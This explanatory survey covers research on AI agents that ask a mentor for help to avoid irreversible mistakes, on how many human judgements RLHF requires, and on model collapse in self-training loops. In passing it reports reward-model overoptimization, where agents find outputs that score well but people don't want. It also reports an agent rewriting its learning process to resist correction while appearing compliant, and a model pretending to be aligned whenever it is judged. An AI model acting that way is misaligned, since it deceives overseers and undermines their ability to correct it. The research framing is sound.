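The agent never sees its payoffs. If it deletes a record and nothing happens, it can't tell whether the risk was zero or 1%. It learns only from the mentor's answers, and because it rarely meets exactly the same case twice, it needs a way to apply those answers to similar cases. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that if the agent applies the mentor's answer for one case to another, the payoff differs from the mentor's by at most a constant L times the distance between the two cases. An answer borrowed from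 a very similar case can therefore do only a little harm.

### Why rare questions can fail

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks for help at a rate that approaches zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that its worst-case regret approaches one, although the mentor is perfectly safe.

In this construction, cases fall at random on a line from 0 to 1, divided into f equal sections. A separate coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is safe there. The unsafe action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where it lowers the payoff by L/(2f). An answer about one section gives no information about the others.

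Suppose an agent makes a hundred million decisions across a million sections, asks 10,000 questions, and L = 1. It never asks a question in at least 99% of the sections, and in those it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action lowers the payoff by one in four million on average. After some 50 million wrong actions, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

Asking more often doesn't help as long as the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of decisions. The proof uses a number of sections between the number of questions and the number of decisions, so most sections still get no question, but each receives enough cases for the small risks to add up. This works only if the mentor's policy becomes more and more complicated, with a VC dimension that grows with the number of sections.

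### Asking about unfamiliar cases

The positive theorem rules out such policies. It assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set with a finite Littlestone dimension, or with a finite VC dimension if no small region of cases is too common. Under either condition, an agent can bring both its regret and its rate of asking down to zero as T grows. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Replace the set of possible policies with a finite list that approximates it, and give every policy on the list the same weight.
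2. At each step, pick a policy at random in proportion to the weights, and see which action it proposes.
3. Among the recorded answers, find the most similar case in which the mentor chose that same action. If it is further away than a set distance, ask her, do what she says and record the answer. Otherwise, take the proposed action.
4. On a small random share of steps, ask anyway, and reduce the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently from the mentor.

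The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each. If one number describes each case, the number of mistakes over T decisions grows as T^(1/3) and the harm from each shrinks as T^(−2/3), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million decisions, this gives 100 mistakes with a risk of 0.01% each, or 1% in total. The bound on questions grows as T^(5/6), which gives 100,000 questions, or one for every ten decisions.

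The agent needs a new distance and a new rate of random questions for each T, because the guarantee covers the whole run. The accumulated risk never falls within a run.

### When would the assistant ask?

Plaut and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm for cases that lie on a line, and it suits the old records. The agent divides the line into buckets, asks about the first case that falls into each one, and applies the answer to the rest of that bucket. After a set number of cases have fallen into a bucket, the agent splits it in half and asks a new question for any half that contains no answer.

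Suppose the records are up to ten years old and the employee would delete those older than seven years and four months. The assistant starts with one-year buckets and splits each after ten decisions:

| Age of record | What the assistant does | What the employee would do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years 5 months | asks, and keeps it | keep |
| 2 years 9 months | keeps it without asking | keep |
| 7 years 8 months | asks, and deletes it | delete |
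| 7 years 1 month | deletes it without asking | keep |
| 7 years 2 months, after the bucket has split | asks, and keeps it | keep |

The fourth decision was an irreversible mistake. But local generalization made it a small risk, because the record was only seven months younger than one the employee had agreed to delete.

In a realistic version the buckets are much narrower. Count the ten-year range as a distance of 1, and let g be the number of buckets at the start. For a policy with a single age limit, the guarantee is at most 5g questions and a regret of at most

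4LT / g².

If L = 0.01, even an answer borrowed from the far end of the range adds at most a 1% risk. With a million decisions and 2,000 buckets, the assistant asks at most 10,000 questions and adds at most 1% to the employee's own chance of catastrophe. If every decision concerned an old record, the assistant would ask at most one question per hundred decisions, which is what she has time for on average. But nearly all the buckets start empty, so about 2,000 of the questions would come on the first day.

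The two bounds together show how the number of questions depends on the extra risk the company will accept. For an extra risk of δ, it is at most about

10√(LT/δ).

Cutting the accepted risk to a quarter doubles the number of questions, and so does quadrupling the number of decisions. The assistant asks less often as its work continues, but the total number of questions keeps growing.

These figures hold for any order of cases, including one chosen by an adversary. If records of all ages arrived at random and the assistant knew that the employee used a single age limit, it could ask only about records for which the remaining possible limits give different answers, as it did for the refund limit. It would then need about 27 questions in a million decisions and would make no mistakes.

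### When actions change what comes next

In the 2024 model, the agent and the mentor are scored on the same series of cases. In many tasks, though, an action changes the situations that follow, and a bad action can permanently prevent the agent from reaching good ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to such environments. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and act separately for T steps, and regret is the difference between their total rewards.

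The proof starts with an algorithm that learns well if it receives the right answer after every step, then modifies it to receive the answer on only a random share of steps. Adding the distance check produces an agent that avoids catastrophe. The last stage of the proof leaves the algorithm unchanged. Because the agent never sees its payoffs, its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including one that measures how far the agent's actions lead it away from the states the mentor would have reached. An agent that avoids "catastrophe" in this sense stays close to those states and earns almost as much reward as the mentor.

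Here the total regret doesn't fall to zero, but the average per step does, which rules out a fixed chance of falling into a trap early on. An agent trapped early would lose reward on all the remaining steps, so its regret would grow in proportion to T.

The guarantee weakens quickly when describing a state takes many numbers. With n numbers, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question and on its average regret both fall as T^(−1/(2n+2)). For n = 1, the bound on the share of questions reaches 1% after a hundred million decisions, or 27 years for the assistant. For n = 2 this takes about 270,000 years, and for n = 10 it takes 10⁴⁴ decisions. The numbers grow so fast because the agent has to cover the whole space of situations with questions, and that space grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of the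 mentor's past decisions could replace many of the questions, but they haven't worked out how many.

### Agents that weigh hypotheses

Earlier research used Bayesian agents, which assign a probability to each hypothesis about the world and update it as evidence arrives. These agents don't need a measure of similarity, but the true hypothesis has to be among those they consider.

Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. It discards hypotheses whose probability has become very small. At regular intervals, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take that action. If one does, the agent delegates the decision to the mentor.

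The mentor must never enter a trap and must have at least some small probability of taking the best action. Even if she is otherwise quite bad at the task, the agent can still learn to act almost optimally, whereas Plaut and colleagues only show that their agent approaches the mentor's level. For an agent that plans about H steps ahead, the bound on the number of delegations grows as H^(1/4), which is 100 for a horizon of a hundred million steps. With 1,000 hypotheses, two actions and a mentor who takes the best action a tenth of the time, the other factors in the bound raise it to about 87 million, before including an unspecified constant.

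*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows infinitely many hypotheses, including every world that a computer program could simulate. The agent takes its most probable hypotheses until they cover a share β of its belief, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case result across those worlds is best. If even that policy might earn nothing, the agent asks the mentor for help. It also compares the policy's worst-case result with how well the mentor would do in a world drawn at random from its beliefs, and is more likely to ask when the mentor might do much better.

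This pessimism makes the agent avoid doing things that have never happened before. Suppose nobody has ever erased the company's whole archive. One hypothesis is that the world works as it really does, except that erasing the archive would reduce all future reward to zero. Until somebody erases the archive, this hypothesis predicts events as well as the truth does, so no evidence counts against it. If β is high enough for the agent to keep considering this hypothesis, the agent won't erase the archive unless the mentor does so first. This works even if the designers never thought of archives, provided the agent's hypotheses can describe erasing one.

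If w is the probability the agent initially gives to this hypothesis, its chance of ever being the first to cause the event is at most

(1 − β)/w.

If w is one in a million and the chance must be at most 1%, β has to be at least 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking approaches zero, but they don't prove how fast this happens. Computing the agent's decisions is intractable except for very simple sets of hypotheses.

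Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) do give a rate for a newer version, in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent believes that very large losses are possible, although its true rewards are always between 0 and 1. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it sees little to gain from a novel plan and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor when its expected value falls below a threshold, and also at random times, to learn what the mentor can do. They prove that it does noticeably worse than its best mentor on only about T^(2/3) of the first T steps.

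The random handovers become rarer over time, but each one lasts longer. Under the schedule in the theorem, after a million steps, an agent that looks about 100 steps ahead has a 1% chance per step of starting a handover. The mentor then acts for 230 steps, so she is still in control about 70% of the time. After a billion steps, she is in control 26% of the time.

### When the assumptions fail

All these guarantees depend on the mentor's safety. If the employee had a one-in-200,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with each decision, she would have only a 0.7% chance of making a million decisions without causing one, and an assistant that matched her would be no safer. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task at all. The employee doesn't have to recognize every dangerous action the assistant might propose, as long as she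 wouldn't take one herself.

Even a rare mistake by the mentor can have lasting effects, because the agent reuses her answers. In the version with 2,000 buckets, one wrong "delete" can decide almost 500 more cases before the bucket splits, and one of the halves then keeps the wrong answer. A change of policy causes the same problem on a larger scale. If the company starts keeping records for nine years, the assistant goes on deleting eight-year-old ones without asking, because they look familiar. Letting old answers expire would keep its rate of asking above zero, as it would in any task where the right answers change over time.

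The agent also needs to know a set of policies that includes the mentor's. If the best policy in its set disagrees with her on 1% of cases, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to T. The distance check still limits the harm from each mistake, but for cases on a line that limit shrinks only as T^(−2/3), so the bound on total harm grows as T^(1/3) instead of falling. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) raises a related problem with agents that can edit themselves. Regret guarantees assume a specified update rule and set of hypotheses. An agent that rewrites its own learning process could become less sensitive to corrections, or lose the ability to learn the safe policy, while still appearing compliant.

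Local generalization fails where the danger changes abruptly. If the law requires the company to keep records for seven years, deleting a record one day before that period ends may be illegal, while deleting one a day after may be fine. The two records are almost the same age, so an agent that judges one by the other could make a dangerous mistake. Describing each record by whether the legal period has ended would solve this, but somebody has to know in advance that the period matters.

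Without local generalization, a simple set of policies is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove this with a hidden interval like the scammers' range. Suppose one action is right inside a range covering a millionth of the cases, the other is right everywhere else, and any mistake is fatal. An agent that asks 10,000 questions in a hundred million decisions has about a 1% chance of asking about the range, but will meet about a hundred cases inside it. Even when local generalization holds, the agent has to measure similarity without error. Plaut and colleagues note that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is a major open problem.

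Finally, the mentor has to answer before the agent acts. If the assistant has 2,000 questions on the first day and the employee can answer only 100 a day, she would need 20 days. If the assistant deleted records in the meantime, it would have no nearby answers to limit the harm. It has to leave those records alone until she replies, which is safe only if waiting does no harm.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can abstain but has no mentor. It starts with a policy that works well on familiar cases. Abstaining always earns zero, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They prove that an agent that always acts on its first case, however unfamiliar, can have an infinite expected loss. But if every case is very unfamiliar, no agent can guarantee that its average regret will fall to zero, because always abstaining may forgo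 a reward at every step, while a single attempt may lose more than all those rewards combined. If cases keep coming from one fixed distribution, however, a cautious agent can learn where acting is worthwhile by starting with cases close to the familiar ones. The bound on its regret grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a case, so the bound is useful only when there are few features.

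## How many human judgements does training from human feedback take?

Reinforcement learning can take millions of trials, far more than a mentor could judge one by one. In RLHF, a reward model scores most of them instead. The amount of human time needed depends on how many judgements the reward model requires and how long its scores remain reliable as the agent changes.

### Label counts from 2017 to 2023

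In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents from scratch to control simulated robots and play Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with more mixed results. The team needed 900 comparisons and less than an hour to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward function.

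In one test with simulated judgements, the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the reward model learned only part of the goal. Some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. In the main experiments, the team therefore collected comparisons throughout training, at a rate inversely proportional to the time already spent. A rate of c/t adds up to c ln t, so the total keeps growing, by the same number of comparisons each time the training time doubles.

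In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used human feedback to train GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, to follow instructions. The resulting model was InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers to some 13,000 prompts and ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts.

The number of judgements depends on whether one counts rankings or the pairwise comparisons within them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and counted this way the total lies between 200,000 and 1.2 million. But many of these comparisons follow from others. Nine answers can be ranked in 9! ways, so a ranking carries at most log₂ 9!, or 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could carry. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons together as if they were independent,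 the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. If each of them had the same chance h of being wrong on every pair, independently of the others, h would be 16%. Training would then need 2.2 times as many judgements as it would from people who never made mistakes, based on the factor 1/(1 − 2h)² from active learning. Some of the disagreement is probably a real difference in taste, which collecting more judgements doesn't remove.

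In 2023, Meta used more than a million comparisons for Llama 2. That year, another language model, LIMA, learned to act as an assistant from only 1,000 carefully chosen example answers and no comparisons. All these systems are now several generations old.

### What pretraining had already supplied

An Atari agent needed 5,500 comparisons to learn one game, while LIMA needed 1,000 examples to learn to answer questions on almost any subject. The main reason is that the Atari agent started untrained, while LIMA's language model had already learned from a huge amount of text what good answers look like, along with many other ways of continuing a prompt. The examples mostly had to show it which of these continuations people wanted. A smaller reason is that a written answer carries more information than a comparison.

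More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, and very little of it concerned computer code. Yet the model could summarize code and answer questions about it, and it sometimes followed instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could do these things too, but it needed more careful prompting.

Two members of the team also spent an hour each looking for text to put before a prompt that would make GPT-3 follow instructions better. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with the added text 71% of the time. The text did not change GPT-3's weights, so GPT-3 already had whatever ability the text brought out.

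In learning theory terms, pretraining makes most of the possible rules very unlikely before the first human judgement. People also wrote the pretraining text, so the label counts for language models leave out most of what people contributed.

### How far a reward model can be trusted

When an agent trains against a reward model, its outputs improve at first. Later it finds outputs that score well but that people don't want, such as long, confident answers that are no more helpful. This is called *overoptimization*. In a course on RLHF, Lambert describes it as a recurring pattern in training runs, where the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline.

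*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect using a large "gold" reward model in place of people, because human judgements would have been expensive. The gold model chose between pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from those choices, and a language model was trained on the smaller models' scores. The gold model then scored the language model's answers to measure their actual quality.

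Let x be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the outputs of the trained model and those of the starting model. It measures how far training has moved the model. For reinforcement learning, the true reward R, measured from its starting value, followed

R = x(α − β ln x).

For *best-of-n*, a simpler method that generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it followed

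R = x(α − βx).

The first coefficient, α, describes how much the true reward rises as the model moves away from its starting point, and β describes how quickly the reward model becomes misleading. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, and it later predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Setting their slopes to zero gives:

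| | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | e^(α/β − 1) | α/(2β) |
| True reward at the peak | βe^(α/β − 1) | α²/(4β) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | e^(α/β) | α/β |

For example, suppose α = 0.9 and β = 0.3 in reinforcement learning. The true reward peaks at 2.2 when x = 7.4. By x = 20 the model is no better than when it started, and beyond that it is worse. The height of the peak is very sensitive to β. Reducing β by a tenth, to 0.27, moves the peak to x = 10 and raises it by a quarter.

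Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β. A larger language model didn't help, because the two sizes they tested peaked at almost the same distance. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the true reward at any given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

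More comparisons raised the true reward and reduced overoptimization, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than guessing. On a measure of prediction error where guessing scores 0.693, reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons scored 0.686. New comparisons helped more than repeated training on the old ones. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the error only to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

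The minimum of about 2,000 comparisons was similar for small and large reward models. This contradicted other findings at OpenAI, so it may be specific to this experiment. The coefficients changed less regularly with the number of comparisons than with the size of the reward model, so the study gives no formula for how many comparisons it takes to train a model a given distance.

### When the old judgements run out

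A given set of human judgements supports only a limited amount of training before the model's quality peaks and starts to fall. To train further without losing quality, developers have to collect new judgements on the current model's outputs and train a new reward model.

Gao and colleagues worked out what this should achieve if α and β stay the same and the distances covered in successive rounds add up. With k rounds of equal length, each round gains (x/k)(α − β ln(x/k)), and the total is

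R = x(α − β ln x + β ln k).

In the example above, training to x = 20 with one set of judgements gains nothing. With three sets, each used for a third of the distance, the reward is 6.6. If every round stops at its own peak, the overseer must supply a new set for every 7.4 units of distance. The number of sets needed depends on how far the model moves, regardless of how many training steps that takes.

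The formula can't hold for every k, because it implies that enough very short rounds would produce unlimited reward. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail below some minimum distance.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF in a similar simulation, with comparisons on 1,000 prompts in each round. In the first round, training beyond a divergence of about 200 nats pushed the true reward below zero. In the fourth, the true reward stayed positive beyond that point too. The improvements became small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in every version they tried.

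Pooling the comparisons from all the rounds worked best. But a reward model trained only on the newest comparisons also did much better than the first reward model, which was trained on the same number. So where the judgements come from matters as well as how many there are, as in imitation learning.

In the most successful version, every round started again from the original language model, so the distances didn't add up as the formula assumes. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest model, keeping the number of comparisons constant, the model never recovered from overoptimizing in the early rounds, and its average true reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. This isn't a fair test of the formula, because each round lasted 6,000 steps whether or not that took the model past its peak. But the result does show that new judgements may come too late if training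 has already gone too far.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, but the peak remains. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements are used in place of the true reward.

### Can the total have a ceiling?

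Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, prove that under stronger assumptions a fixed number of judgements is enough, however long the agent keeps learning. They assume that d known features describe every answer and that an answer's value is a weighted sum of its features, so the agent has to learn only the d weights. The *gap* is the smallest difference in value between the best answer to a prompt and any worse one.

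For each prompt, the agent picks two answers and checks how well the earlier judgements determine the difference in value between the answers. If the remaining uncertainty is at least a threshold Γ, it asks which answer is better and updates its estimates.

The number of questions is limited because the agent asks only when its uncertainty is above Γ, and every answer reduces it. With d independent directions in which to be uncertain, this can happen only about d/Γ² times. The error in the estimated difference is at most about √d times the uncertainty. With Γ at about gap/√d, the error is therefore too small for the agent to mistake a worse answer for the best one. Substituting this value of Γ, the number of questions is at most about

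d² / gap²,

ignoring constants and logarithms. An earlier bound was larger by the cube of the number of possible answers, which made it useless for language.

For ten features and a gap of 0.1, the new bound is 10,000 questions, however many prompts the agent handles. For 4,000 features, a more realistic number for a language model, it is 1.6 billion. The agent must also know the gap in advance or find a suitable value by trial and error. In language the gap may be close to zero, because two replies can be almost equally good. If people's preferences change, the agent has to learn the weights again, and the bound no longer holds.

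The linear model also rules out the main cause of overoptimization, which is that a real reward model can be wrong about answers unlike any it has seen. In the linear model, once the agent knows the weights, its estimates are right even for those answers.

Ji and colleagues also tested a practical version, which their theorem doesn't cover. When the language model predicts with high confidence which of two answers people would prefer, it trains on that prediction. Otherwise it trains on a human label. With 32,000 human labels, the model scored an average of 59.01 across six benchmarks, compared with 58.66 for ordinary training on all 62,000.

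The result is weaker than it looks. Ordinary training had already reached 58.60 after about 36,000 labels, so the remaining 26,000 added almost nothing. The method's whole advantage comes from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On the other five, it did slightly worse on average than ordinary training. When the team left out the model's own predictions, the method scored below ordinary training, even with 43,000 labels. Much of the benefit therefore came from training the model on its own confident guesses, which would also reinforce confident mistakes.

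Choosing questions by uncertainty can fail completely if the agent asks about the wrong pairs. Suppose the office assistant can answer a complaint with a refund, a voucher or an apology, and the employee prefers the refund. The assistant doesn't know how the voucher and the apology compare with the refund, so it explores those two. But if it also draws both options for each question from those two, it keeps asking her to compare the voucher with the apology and never learns how either compares with the refund.

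*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that an existing method can get stuck in this way. In the paper's example, the method has at least a 16% chance of staying far from the best policy for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the ratio of the range of possible rewards to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If this ratio is 20, that is more than 240 million rounds.

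Their remedy is to compare an answer from the current version of the agent with one from the previous version, so that the comparison is about the difference the agent is trying to learn. They prove that this avoids the exponential delay, but only for a single prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. Their bound on the total loss grows at least with the square of the length of the list, so it is of little use for language, where the list is practically endless.

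### Matching 200,000 judgements with fewer than 20,000

The largest measured saving comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters, on up to 200,000 prompts covering subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. For each prompt, the model produced two answers and received one judgement. The judgements came from a simulator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The team compared four methods:

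| Method | Source of the answers to compare | When the language model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | the original model | after all the judgements are in |
| Periodic | the latest version | every 25,600 judgements, with training starting again from the original model |
| Online | the current version | after every 64 judgements |
| Information-directed exploration | the current version, using the pair whose outcome is most uncertain | after every 64 judgements |

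To find the most uncertain pair, the fourth method generates 16 answers to a prompt, which form 120 pairs. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict which answer in a pair would win. The method sends the judge the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most, much as an active learner requests labels for examples on which its remaining rules disagree. For example, one prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Asking the judge to choose between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment" would have wasted a judgement. The predictions varied most for "positive" and "Neutral".

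Christiano and colleagues tried a version of information-directed exploration in 2017, with only three networks, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. In the 2026 experiment it produced the best results, measured by how often the simulator preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 1,000 prompts not used in training. Offline training did much worse than the other three methods. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 judgements to match offline training on 200,000. At 100 judgements a day, 20,000 would take less than seven months to collect and 200,000 would take five and a half years.

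Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Developers could go back to a version from before the collapse, or delay it by slowing the learning down, but both gave worse results. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to every training signal.

The paper doesn't explain the collapse, but its formula suggests a reason. If the reward model gives an answer a probability p of beating its rival, the training signal for that answer is p − ½. At p = 0.8, the better answer gets +0.3 and the worse one gets −0.3. The two signals always sum to zero, so training discourages the model's answers as strongly as it encourages them. Discouraging an answer lowers its probability but doesn't determine which other answers become more likely. Some of that probability can go to text that the model would hardly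 ever have written and that nobody has judged.

With a nudge of 0.05, the signals become +0.35 and −0.25, which add up to twice the nudge. On balance, this makes the model more likely to write the kind of answers it already produces. The effect would cancel out on average if the model sampled from all possible tokens, but it chooses each token from the five it considers most likely, so the nudge moves probability towards those five and away from the rest. This would counteract a drift into strange text, though the team didn't test whether the nudge works this way.

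The tenfold saving is a measurement. The team also projects a thousandfold saving, with a million judgements doing the work of a billion offline ones, and this is an extrapolation. They fitted the win rate after n judgements with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where a and b differ between methods. For offline training, the projection extends the curve to 5,000 times the largest number of judgements available in the experiment.

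Small errors in the curves would change the projection a great deal. The saving grows from tenfold at 20,000 judgements to a thousandfold at a million only if the exponent b is about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline training. If it were 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million judgements would be about 230-fold.

The simulator also makes the task easier than people would. It applies the same standard to every pair, and its choices follow the same formula that the reward model uses to predict them. In the 2017 robot experiments, real judgements ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except in one case where they were more useful. Human inconsistency would affect offline training too, so the tenfold ratio might hold even if both methods needed more judgements.

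### The long run

In *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?*, Jacob Hilton, who worked on the overoptimization study with Gao and Schulman, asked how these numbers will change. He thinks the answer should affect what researchers work on now. If alignment takes a lot of data, developers will have to delegate the judging to many people, train them, check their work and guard against sabotage. If it takes little, developers can examine every example closely and perhaps involve the public in choosing the data.

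Hilton argues that larger pretrained models learn a given task from fewer examples, and that models might themselves do most of the reasoning about what is good for people. In the limit, a model that fully understood the instruction to do what its overseers intend would need very little information to be trained to follow it.

A reward carries little information, and agents that start from scratch need tens or hundreds of millions of samples to play simple video games very well. Even very large models should still need some minimum amount of data. As models take on harder and more specialized work, it may take more information to describe what people want from them. Developers may also prefer to pay for more human data if the alternatives are unstable, or if a model that knows how people evaluate it is more likely to exploit the evaluation.

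One commenter on the post proposed aiming for less than a few hundred hours of human feedback and relying mostly on unlabelled data. Hilton also suspected that little data might be enough in the end, but pointed out that RLHF was then using thousands of hours. He thought developers would probably be willing to spend more than 1% of their training costs on alignment, which could pay for over a hundred times as much data. Another commenter mentioned Google's search engine, for which thousands of professional raters follow a 200-page handbook on what makes a good result.

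The DeepMind experiment makes the lower figure look more realistic for ordinary helpfulness. If a person takes a minute to compare two answers, 300 hours is enough for 18,000 comparisons, about as many as information-directed exploration used. But the experiment tested only whether a judge preferred the answers, so it doesn't address two of the objections in the discussion. One commenter noted that many policies can fit the same data, and that only some of them behave well elsewhere. Another worried that a model might already have goals of its own by the time it understands what people want, and could then pretend to be aligned. If it gives the answers people prefer whenever they are judging, more judgements of the same kind won't reveal that it is pretending.

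## How much outside data does a model trained on its own output need?

In Ji and colleagues' experiment, the model produced some of the preference labels. In a self-training loop, the model produces much or all of its training data, and any outside data serves the same purpose as the overseer's corrections.

Suppose the employee's replies to customers average 100 words, with a standard deviation of 20. The office assistant fits a bell curve to the lengths of 100 of her replies, writes 100 replies with lengths drawn from that curve, and throws hers away. The next night it fits a new curve to its own 100 replies, and so on:

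| Nights | Typical standard deviation (words) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 100 | 12 |
| 500 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 |

Eventually, all the replies have almost the same length. Each night's estimate of the spread is slightly too high or too low, and these errors multiply. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves the spread 1% smaller. The average also drifts, because nothing corrects it. In about half of runs, the average ends up more than 16 words away from 100.

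Researchers call this kind of decay *model collapse*. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove that the time a bell curve takes to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. If the assistant learned from 10,000 replies a night, the spread would take about 38 years to halve.

Rare cases disappear much sooner. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, a kind of reply that occurs once in the original data has only a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds, however large the data set is. One that occurs ten times has an 82% chance of surviving ten rounds and an 18% chance of surviving 100. If the rare reply is a refusal to a scammer, the assistant could stop giving it within days.

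### Mixing in real data

Now suppose the assistant trains each night on L of its own replies for every real one. If its average reply length is off by x words, the average of the mixture is off by only xL/(1 + L), because the real replies have the correct average. Each night therefore multiplies the error by L/(1 + L), which is below one for any finite L. With 1% real data, L is 99 and the factor is 0.99, so the error halves in 69 nights.

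Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, prove a result for a broad class of models, including image generators. A model that starts close enough to the best one its design allows will return to it if

L(1 + c) < 1/2, where c = Kε/m.

- L is the ratio of synthetic to real data in each round.
- ε is the distance between the real data and the output of the best model the design allows. With unlimited data, this is also the error of the first model.
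- m measures how sharply the fit to the real data worsens as the model's parameters move away from their best values.
- K limits how much that sharpness can vary from one data point to another.

Each round then multiplies the deviation by at most L(1 + c) / (1 − L(1 + c)). With c = 0.25 and one synthetic example per five real ones (L = 0.2), each round removes at least two-thirds of the deviation. For the same c, the deviation is guaranteed to shrink only if L is below 0.4, which means more than about 71% of the data must be real. Even with a perfect design (c = 0), the guarantee requires more than two-thirds of the data to be real.

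The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When c = 0, the deviation is multiplied by exactly L/(1 + L) each round, as in the example of reply lengths. It therefore halves every round when the amounts of real and synthetic data are equal, even though the theorem gives no guarantee in that case. The limit of one half comes from a conservative step in the proof. Bertrand and colleagues show only that some real data is necessary in general, since a bell curve collapses without it.

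In one set of experiments, a generator of small images stayed stable when trained on up to as much synthetic data as real data. The same type of model trained on faces was stable only with less than half as much synthetic data as real data. Both got worse when trained on synthetic data alone.

The theorem also assumes that each version starts training from the previous version's parameters. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that they know of no frontier model trained this way. The assumption better fits an assistant that updates itself every night.

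The real data can be the same set in every round. It always pulls the model towards the same point, so errors can't accumulate from round to round, but the model inherits the set's sampling error. With 100 real replies among 10,000, the assistant's average reply length would typically be off by about 2.4 words if the 100 were always the same, and by about 1.4 words if the employee supplied new ones each night. A fixed set also doesn't help when the target changes, because its replies still follow the old refund policy.

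### When the loop has a hard threshold

So far the assistant has given each answer with the probability it learned. Language models often run at a *temperature* T below one, which makes likely answers even more likely. Each probability p becomes p^(1/T), and the results are rescaled to add up to one.

Suppose a certain complaint should lead to a refund half the time and a voucher half the time, but the assistant has learned to choose refunds with a probability of 51%. At T = 0.8 it actually chooses them 51.25% of the time. The deviation has grown by a factor of 1/T, or 1.25, and the next version learns from the result. If a share s of the training data is human, each round multiplies a small deviation by (1 − s)/T, so it shrinks only if

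s > 1 − T.

There is a hard threshold at 20% human data. With 1%, the assistant ends up choosing the same remedy more than 99% of the time.

Correcting a model that has already gone wrong may take more human data than preventing the problem. Suppose there are 10,000 equally good answers. With 30% human data at T = 0.8, small imbalances still die out, but the same equation has a second stable state in which the model gives one answer 96% of the time.

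This equation comes from earlier work. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) extend that work to give a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability. They argue that an earlier guarantee was too optimistic because it used the ordinary straight-line distance between probability distributions. By that measure, two models that share no answers at all can be only 0.02 apart when there are 10,000 possible answers. Using a measure that doesn't shrink as the number of possible answers grows, they find that more human data is needed, and that the amount increases with the number of possible answers.

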